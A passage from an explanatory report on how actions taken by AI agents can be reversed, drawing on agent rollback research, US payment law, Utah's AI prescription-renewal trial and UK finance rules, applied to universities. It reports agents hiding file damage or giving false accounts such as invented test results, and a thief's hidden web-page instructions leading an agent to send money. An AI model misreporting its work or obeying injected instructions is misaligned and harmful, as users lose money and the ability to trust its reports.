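2. If a call fails, it retries when the fault looks temporary, and otherwise asks a model for an alternative.
3. If that fails too, it reads the log and runs the compensating action for each completed step, starting with the latest.
4. It tells the agent what it reversed, so that the agent doesn't continue as if the bookings still existed.

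A developer can list in advance which action undoes another, for example "cancel flight" for "book flight". Otherwise, the system uses a model to find these pairs.

In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The system correctly cancelled the first two bookings in two of three runs. SagaLLM succeeded once, and agents without a recovery system never did. But when Perera and colleagues repeated the test with a more advanced model, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before using it.

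Reversal can also go wrong by doing too much. In one unlimited run of a task that couldn't be completed, SagaLLM kept replanning and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions. If these had been real cancellations, they would have done more harm than the original fault.

Perera and colleagues' system also assumes that a tool with no known compensating action has no side effects. Sending an email to an adviser has no compensating action, so the system would treat it as harmless. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) takes a safer approach. It classifies each action beforehand as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit permission for non-compensable actions.

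A deeper limitation is that these systems mostly respond to errors. If a seat had been free in the statistics course and the agent had completed a swap the student didn't want, no step would have failed, so nothing would have triggered a reversal unless someone noticed the mistake.

Most research on long-running agents does not address this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and state over time, found only 27 with any rollback mechanism.

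### What happens when agents damage files

The best evidence on recovery concerns files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study mentioned earlier, covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. It analysed the harm in 207 of them, leaving out reports of weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause damage. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

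These figures show how often reversal depends on luck, such as whether the user happened to have a backup. They don't measure the chance that an agent's mistake will be permanent, because people post about disasters more often than about small annoyances.

Agents were little help in detecting the damage. In the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. Most users noticed the damage immediately, but 10% noticed only later and 8% had not noticed at all. The true share of unnoticed damage is probably higher, because people rarely report damage they haven't noticed.

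Missing or inadequate user review contributed to the problems in 105 of the 290 reports, including the 80 in which the user had chosen automatic approval. Model mistakes contributed in 168 reports, and weak safeguards in the surrounding software in 218. Many reports had more than one cause.

#### A filesystem with an undo

The researchers responded by building YoloFS, a filesystem (the part of a computer's software that stores and retrieves files) designed for agents. It combines three of the protections described above:

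- It stages every change until the user commits it. The agent can't commit its own work.
- It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so that the agent can go back a step.
- It asks the user before the agent opens a file outside the permitted folders, because nobody can undo the reading of a password.

YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage. For instance, one tool meant to tidy up code also deleted documentation. With YoloFS, the Claude Code agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. Without it, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user about the other.

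In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied a project to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be a normal part of the job. The changes were still waiting for the user's decision, but no users took part, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have caught them. Programmers in other experiments often missed faults in finished work.

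YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine tasks, it prompted the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and nearly all the tasks succeeded either way. This is a good result for a safeguard, though the tasks were short and the test projects tiny. YoloFS can't reverse anything outside the computer's files. It could restore a deleted essay but couldn't withdraw one that the agent had already submitted to Canvas.

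### Reversing the timetable agent's actions

In the timetable case, the agent's actions affected three different people or offices, and each effect needs its own remedy:

| Effect | Closest remedy | Who must act | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student loses her place in History 110 | Enrol her again | The student, or the registrar if the course is full | Someone takes the seat, or the deadline for adding courses passes |
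| The adviser receives an email | Send a correction | The student, or the agent with her approval | The adviser has already acted on it |
| Her aid falls | Recalculate it | The aid office | The college's cut-off date for enrolment changes |

Time matters most for the seat. Suppose there is a 10% chance each hour that another student takes it. The chance that it is still free would be 90% after one hour but only about 8% after a day (0.9^24). A system that re-enrolled her as soon as the statistics course proved full would almost certainly have succeeded, while a student who checked the next evening would probably be too late.

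The agent should re-enrol the student before sending her adviser a correction, even though a saga normally reverses the latest step first. She can't tell the adviser what help she needs until she knows whether she has her seat back. The adviser will still have read the first email, so the correction can't take back any mention that she was struggling.

Re-enrolling her may not automatically restore her aid. If the aid office has already reduced her grant, a staff member may have to review the change, and an agent can only prepare the request.

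#### Disclosures and exams

If an agent sends a transcript showing a failed course to the wrong employer, the university can ask the employer to delete it and can tell the student what happened. Both steps are worth taking because they may stop the transcript from spreading. But the university can't check every copy, and whoever read the transcript will still know that the student failed a course.

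A submitted exam is hard to reverse for a similar reason. Suppose an agent opens a timed test by mistake and submits it half finished. The instructor can delete the attempt and reopen the test, but the student may have seen the questions, so a second score wouldn't mean the same thing. Giving the student a different set of questions, which is a compensating action, would be fairer, but it would take the instructor an afternoon to write them.

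### Cancelling a contract the agent made

Some reversals depend on law rather than software. In an example from Proskauer, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and the agent orders 101 two-packs. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets people out of some transactions caused by automated mistakes, but it probably doesn't cover this one.

The West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error* mainly protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. She can cancel the effect of her error if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. To do so, she must promptly tell the other side, return or destroy what she received as instructed, and not have benefited from it. A shop can't remove this right through its terms.

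A student who types "11" instead of "1" when ordering a calculator from a shop's chatbot can probably cancel the order if the chatbot completes the sale without a confirmation screen. If her own agent makes the same mistake, the error is neither hers nor caused by the shop's electronic agent. According to the drafters' commentary, the right to cancel covers only errors by people.

Another rule in section 10 applies if both sides agreed to use a procedure that detects errors but only one followed it. That side can cancel if the procedure would have caught the mistake. Few shoppers have such an agreement with a shop.

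The ordinary law of mistake covers everything else, and it sometimes releases one party if the other had reason to know about the error. An order for 202 boxes of dog food to a small flat might qualify, but a booking at a hotel in the wrong part of New York would not. Proskauer expects users to be bound by default and then to seek compensation from the agent's developer, which most developers' terms try to exclude. For a single unwanted purchase, the shop's returns policy will usually help more than these rules.

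### Disputing a payment

A person who can't cancel a purchase may try to get the money back through her bank. US law caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments if she gives proper notice, typically at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). But a payment by the user's own agent may count as authorised even if it broke her instructions.

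#### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account. *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explains that a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and she received no benefit. If she gave someone her card or login, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use it.

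The exclusion dates from a time when that person was usually a relative or friend. Under an older edition of the official commentary, *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, a consumer is fully liable if she gives her card to a family member or co-worker who then uses it beyond what she authorized.

This rule is hard to apply to software, because CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits "person" to human beings and organisations. But the student could lose either way. If the agent is only her tool, she made the payment herself, and if the company behind the agent made it, she gave that company access. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) likewise concludes that a payment is presumed authorised even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended.

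It isn't settled whether banks must cover the cost of agents' mistakes. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that they may have to, because Regulation E requires them to correct "incorrect" transfers. That argument seems weaker if the bank sent exactly the amount the agent requested.

If a thief steals a student's login from her agent's provider and empties her bank account, the transfer is unauthorised, and the bank can't refuse her claim on the grounds that she was careless. It is less clear who pays if a thief hides instructions in a web page and her own agent follows them and sends the money.

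A consumer generally has 60 days to report an error after the bank sends the statement showing it, and the bank must then investigate promptly. Disconnecting an agent in its own app doesn't notify the bank, so a student who stops trusting an agent should also contact the bank.

#### Credit cards

Credit cards offer another way to recover the money. Under the rules Goodwin describes, a charge is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, so an overspending agent's charge may well count as authorised. But a consumer can still dispute a charge for goods she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. A consumer whose agent buys a $240 edition of a textbook instead of the $80 one has a better chance of winning the dispute if she refuses the parcel than if she opens it and starts reading.

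Card networks add their own protections, including chargebacks, which take a disputed payment back from the merchant. Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that agents looking for lower prices may pay through newer systems, such as stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), that may lack these protections. The association represents banks that earn fees from cards, but the concern is reasonable. An agent that saves its user $3 by choosing another payment method may also give up her best chance of a refund, so she should be able to restrict it to one card.

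Some companies have offered to pay for agents' mistakes. American Express pledged to do so in April 2026 (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). General rules are developing slowly. According to Chargeflow (2026), a vendor of dispute software, Visa gave agent platforms new duties in October but no separate dispute rules, and the European Commission's November proposal on contracts made by AI agents is not yet law.

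### Whether reversible actions need approval

In three common situations, an agent should ask the user before acting even if the action is reversible. Designers often assume that an agent can take any reversible action without asking, because users approve most prompts anyway and a reversible mistake seems to do little harm.

A user may fail to undo an agent's action because she doesn't know about it. Suppose an agent tidies a student's inbox by adding a filter that archives messages from the housing office. She could delete the filter in five seconds, but she doesn't know it exists, and she misses the deadline for her room.

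The student may also find out too late to undo the agent's action. Dropping a course can be reversed on the first day of term but often not by the third week, so a label that calls "drop course" reversible would be wrong for part of every term.

Other people may rely on an agent's action before it is undone. If an agent tells a student's lab partners that she is leaving their group, she can write to them an hour later to say it was a mistake. By then they may have invited someone else, and putting her back would mean removing a person who did nothing wrong.

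A better rule is that an agent may act without approval if the user will probably hear about the action in time to reverse it before anyone else relies on it. Under this rule, an agent may save a draft timetable without asking, but it may drop a course without asking only if the university holds the student's seat.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make it clearer to users when they can undo an agent's action. A useful notice would give the actual limit, such as "you can take this course back until 5 p.m. on Friday", instead of the word "reversible".

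### What an institution has to build

A university that wants to rely on reversal can start with the register of consequential actions that the World Economic Forum recommends and add to each entry a compensating action and the deadline for taking it.

For course changes, the most valuable feature is a swap that keeps the student in the old course if the new one is full. A one-day hold on drops would add protection. The university often can't tell a student from her browser agent, so the hold would have to apply to everyone. It would also make students on the waiting list wait another day, which matters in the first week of term. A shorter hold, or one only for drops that take a student below 12 credits, would reduce these delays.

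The student must also hear about the change through a channel the agent doesn't control. The agent could archive an email before she reads it, so a text message to her phone would be safer. The cancel link should require her to confirm the cancellation herself, or the agent could cancel a drop she wanted.

Staff need the power to repair damage that software can't. A registrar could keep a few places in large courses for students who lost theirs through an error, and the aid office could wait until a disputed drop is settled before reducing a grant. If neither is possible and the university's own agent caused the loss, the university should have a fund to pay for it, so that the student doesn't have to sue.

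One mistake can also affect many students. If an agent reads a wrong prerequisite from the catalogue, it may drop courses for 60 students before anyone notices. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every effect an agent has on outside systems to the records that led to it. With these links, the university could correct the catalogue, find all 60 students and contact them the same day, including those who hadn't yet noticed.

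Before term starts, a university can test how quickly it can undo an agent's actions. It could create a fictional student, have an agent drop one of her courses and email her adviser, and time how long staff take to restore her enrolment, send the adviser a correction and check her financial aid. If the repair takes nine days and the deadline for adding courses is seven days away, students can't rely on it.

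## How health care, finance and public services set the limits

Hospitals, banks and benefits offices, like registrars, have to decide how much an agent may do in another person's affairs. Four questions make their answers easier to compare with those in education: what an agent may do alone, who must approve the rest, what record the organisation keeps, and how a person can get a result changed.

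### Health records and HIPAA

The main US rules on the privacy of health records come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. They bind health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and their "business associates", the companies that handle patient records for them. A hospital that buys an AI agent for billing must sign a contract that holds the vendor to HIPAA's limits.

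Under the minimum-necessary rule, these organisations must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request no more patient information than a task needs. A billing agent needs the date and code of a visit, but not the therapist's notes. The rule doesn't apply when a hospital sends records to a doctor for treatment, when a patient has signed an authorisation, or when the hospital gives a patient her own records.

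Patients can see everything in their records, so their own agents usually can too. If a patient signs in to the hospital's website and lets a consumer agent read the page, the hospital has disclosed the record to her, and she has passed it on. The agent's provider works for her rather than for the hospital, so HIPAA generally doesn't bind it, just as FERPA doesn't bind the provider of a student's browser agent.

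Suppose she asks the agent to find a physiotherapist who takes her insurance. It needs her referral and the name of her plan, but it may also read an old diagnosis of depression, which the hospital's scheduling agent should not be able to access. The FTC can act against a provider that breaks its privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users about leaks and unauthorised sharing. Washington and a few other states also regulate consumer health data. These other laws give her some protection, but she can't assume that any of them will limit her agent to the minimum necessary information.

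Like FERPA, HIPAA regulates information rather than actions. Whether an agent may renew a prescription depends mostly on state rules about who can practise medicine.

### Utah's prescription trial

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The aim is for it to do so without a doctor deciding each case. State law normally reserves that decision to licensed professionals, but Utah has a "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials suspend particular rules for a limited test. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed the previous October. A renewal works like this:

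1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label.
2. The system checks her prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database.
3. It asks about her condition, side effects, allergies and other medicines, and whether the drug is working.
4. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor.

The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood-pressure pills. The system can't renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. The patient or pharmacist can ask for a doctor to review the renewal.

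#### Early checks by doctors

Human review decreases in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check each renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic's founders described a more demanding first stage to Fortune (2026), with 250 checks for each category of medication. The agreement sorts the 192 drugs into nine classes, so 250 checks for each class would make 2,250. By contrast, 250 patients spread over all the drugs would average 1.3 per drug, so doctors might never see the system handle some of them.

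Even if a system made no dangerous errors in its first 250 cases, its error rate would still be in considerable doubt. A system that makes such errors in 1.2% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 250 cases without one (0.988^250). For 1,250 cases, the error rate that gives the same 5% chance is about 0.24%, or 240 dangerous renewals per 100,000.

#### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the trial was still in its first stage after seven months, with a doctor approving every renewal. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

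The 97% figure favors the system because the second doctor saw only the cases the first had not approved. A fairer test would also send second doctors some of the approved cases to see how many they would have stopped. All the reviewers worked with Doctronic and judged the information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. The state has since started an independent review.

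The system referred the other 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. That would save doctors time, but the system could then approve some of the cases that doctors rightly stopped.

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company will measure but sets no pass mark. Utah was stricter with Legion, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's system more than 98% of the time in the first 250 cases, and more than 99% in the next 1,000. Neither of Doctronic's figures would meet the 98% threshold.

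After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits, which it planned to measure later.

#### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had begun. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members called for the trial's immediate suspension, arguing that a doctor must reassess the patient for every refill. The board's chair, Alan Smith, later pointed out that the list of drugs included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that patients' conditions have often changed after six months. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the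 University of Pennsylvania, thought Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that officials refused to suspend the trial because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That is a good reason for the first stage, but it doesn't cover the second, when a patient may have taken the drug before a doctor reviews the case.

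The state's better argument is that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the board suggests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes doctors approving refills from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists giving emergency refills without seeing a full medical record. Going without a refill also harms patients. But the memorandum concedes that a pharmacist can talk to the patient in person, and that long-term records matter most for chronic conditions, the kind Doctronic treats.

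The memorandum recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or see a doctor by video, but not require either. The stated reason was that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests. This is doubtful, because the signed list included metformin, for diabetes, and levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and doctors normally order regular blood tests for patients on either drug. Even the minimum information necessary for a safe renewal can therefore be extensive.

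Officials proposed tightening some rules by removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring questions about bleeding before each refill of three drugs that prevent clots. Patients on those drugs would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days.

#### Insurance, records and new drugs

Fortune reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI and holds it to the same legal standard as a doctor. Yet the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The insurance is of little use to patients who have signed away their claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists updated liability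 terms among the changes to the trial.

Doctronic must log every decision and report to the state each month. The agreement exempts the system from a telehealth rule that patients must be able to get their medical records. Privacy law still applies, so patients may be able to get them under HIPAA's right of access.

Utah has since gone beyond renewals. In a trial that began in the autumn, Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne creams to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 500 daily, and then check a weekly sample. The system can choose only among preapproved treatments. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, pointed out that a state can't waive federal law, which may require the Food and Drug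 Administration to review such a product before release.

### Agents that handle money

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for financial agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November 2026. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions. A company may need FCA authorisation for these activities even if it calls itself a technology provider.

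Suppose a student asks an agent what to do with £2,000. The provider probably needs no authorisation if the agent only explains how savings accounts work. It may need authorisation if the agent recommends a particular fund, because that can be financial advice. Arranging a loan can be credit broking, and paying from her account can be a payment service. The student experiences all of this as one conversation, and a software update could enable an agent that only explained accounts to arrange loans or make payments.

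Authorisation also affects what she can do if the agent makes a mistake. Customers of authorised firms can usually complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. She generally wouldn't have that option if the provider needed authorisation but didn't have it.

Banks and other regulated firms remain responsible for the AI they use, including systems they buy. They must understand how much autonomy a system has and be able to control it while it runs. The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules, also requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers.

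The FCA expects firms to prepare for customers' own agents too. A bank should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and how she can get help. It should also consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions at all. The FCA does not set an amount above which a person must approve a payment, but UK banks can already enforce such a limit through variable recurring payments. The customer lets a company take money from her account up to a maximum per payment and per month, and her bank refuses anything above it.

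In the US, brokers answer to FINRA, an industry body that works under the Securities and Exchange Commission. In its annual oversight report for 2026, FINRA warned of agents that act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended. It suggested that firms restrict what agents can do, decide where a person must be involved and track each agent's actions. The report creates no new duties, but an older FINRA rule already governs authority that customers delegate to brokers. A broker may choose trades for a customer only if the customer has authorised a named individual in writing and the firm has accepted the arrangement. The firm must then promptly approve each of these trades and review the account often. The rule doesn't cover an agent that the customer runs herself.

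### Know Your Agent

A benefits office can't choose its customers, and the people it serves can't go to a competitor. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior managers from the consultancy Public Digital, proposes that such services run three checks on every consequential request:

1. **Who sent the agent?** The service verifies the digital signature of the company or person running it.
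2. **What did the person allow?** The permission must cover this exact action, and must not have expired or been cancelled.
3. **Is the action within the service's own limits?** These can include a spending cap, a list of permitted actions, and a fresh confirmation from the person before anything unusual or irreversible.

If the request passes, the service carries it out and sends the person a receipt. If not, the service refuses and gives a reason.

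The first two checks are similar to the checks on the timetable agent's token, so they also don't catch browser agents that never identify themselves. The service's own limits still apply to those agents.

#### Why a benefits claim differs from a purchase

Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that signed instructions and tight limits can work together, but doesn't yet know whether the approach will suit benefits, health or housing, and there are good reasons to doubt that it will.

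A spending cap limits the damage from a bad purchase, but nothing similar limits the damage from a bad benefits claim, because the loss depends on what the agent tells the benefits office. Suppose a disabled woman in England lets an agent complete her claim for Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for people with long-term conditions. The form asks how far she can walk, and the agent finds a 300-metre walk in her phone's records and reports it. But the walk left her in bed for two days, and the test is whether she can cover the distance safely and repeatedly. She could lose the benefit even though the agent's answer is accurate, within her permission and properly signed.

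An error that overstates what a claimant is owed could leave her with money to repay, or even under investigation for fraud. The agent can prepare the answers, as it can for a student's financial-aid form, but the claimant should confirm each statement about her own life.

Correcting a benefits decision is much more complicated than returning a purchase. In the UK, a claimant normally has a month to ask the benefits department to reconsider, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. She may have no money for rent while she waits. A receipt would help her only if it included the answers the agent gave on her behalf and the deadline for challenging the decision.

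The UK benefits department can appoint someone to act for claimants who can't manage their own affairs. An AI agent would then have to prove that this representative gave it permission and had the power to do so.

In a later post, Loosemore argued that the rules for public services shouldn't become a subset of the rules for shopping. As of mid-November, Loosemore knew of no published UK government position on agents that act for citizens. The UK regulators' joint statement on personal agents is mainly about consumers.

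Know Your Agent wouldn't solve the problem of volume either. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a commercial AI platform began to file them. If staffing stayed the same, each objection would get a fifth of the time. Many of the objections may be justified, so the municipality can't fairly respond just by making it harder to object.

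### What education could borrow

| | Health care: Utah's Doctronic trial | Finance: UK | Public services: Know Your Agent | Education: US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may an agent do alone? | Nothing in the first stage; later, renew listed drugs | What the customer has agreed to and the firm accepts | Act within the person's permission and the service's limits | Whatever the school's rules and contracts allow |
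| Who approves the rest? | A doctor | The customer or the firm | The person, through a fresh confirmation | The student, parent or staff, depending on the decision |
| What record is kept? | A log of each decision, with monthly reports to the state | Evidence that the firm understands and controls the system | A record of the checks and a receipt | Often only what the vendor's contract requires |
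| How can a person get a result changed? | Ask for a doctor, complain to the state or sue | Complain to the firm, then usually the ombudsman | Challenge it using the receipt | Use the school's procedures; FERPA only corrects records |

#### Staged release

Staged release would suit a university's own advising agent. Advisers could approve the agent's first 250 course changes before they took effect, check the next 1,000 within a day, and then check a sample of the rest. The university should set a pass mark in advance, as Utah did for Legion. It should also count each kind of action separately, because a good record of adding courses would be weak evidence that the agent can drop them correctly.

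The second stage, in which staff check actions after the agent has taken them, needs more care in education than in medicine. A doctor who finds a mistaken prescription renewal the next morning can phone the patient, who may have taken only one pill, but an adviser who finds a mistaken course drop may be too late to recover the student's seat. The university should therefore move to this stage only for actions it can hold or reverse.

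#### Licensing

Bressman thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. The state is studying several permanent models, including one combining federal evaluation with a supervised "digital residency". Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes licensing for medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their income. Those fears may explain some of the resistance, but Meier's explanation doesn't address Smith's point about ulcers.

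A general licence would work less well in education. Medical guidelines are broadly similar across hospitals, but each university has its own prerequisites and degree rules, and an agent that passed a national test could still misread them. The FCA authorises companies for particular activities, which seems a better model. A state could require approval for software that grades pupils or places them in courses, but not for software that sends deadline reminders. Requiring approval would be most useful in public schools, where families can't choose the vendor. It would also favour large companies that can afford the process, so the state would have to keep the cost down.

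#### Receipts

Receipts would be the easiest practice to copy, because a school can issue them without a new law and without knowing whether the user is a person or an agent. Deciding who gets them is harder. A parent should see that an agent changed her 15-year-old son's courses, but he may stop asking for help with fractions if she also gets a receipt each time he does.

#### Work that the student needs to do

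An agent that gets a patient the right pills has done all she needed, because she gains nothing from spending two hours on a refill herself. But a student who gets the right answers from an agent may not learn what she came to learn, because struggling with a problem is part of how she learns to solve it.

Doctronic's main test in Utah is how often the system and a doctor reach the same decision. That test would mislead a school, because a homework agent that agreed with the teacher on every answer would get a perfect score even if its users learned nothing. A school would have to test what students can do later, without the agent. Agreement with an expert is still a reasonable measure for administrative work, such as checking whether a student has met her degree requirements.

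#### Users who are children

The other domains avoid many of the problems with children by excluding them. Nolla's trial is open only to adults, and lenders rarely deal with anyone under 18. Schools can't exclude children, and regulatory sandboxes already extend to schools. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* notes that the Utah office had previously made an agreement with ElizaChat, whose mental health app schools can offer to teenagers.

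Know Your Agent's second check assumes that one person can give permission. When a school's agent acts for a 12-year-old, the school may need the pupil's wishes, a parent's consent and a teacher's judgement, and it has to decide which takes priority for each kind of action. Loosemore gives the example of a parent whose agent applies for support for a child with special educational needs. The parent can authorise the application, but the child may never have seen how the agent described their difficulties.
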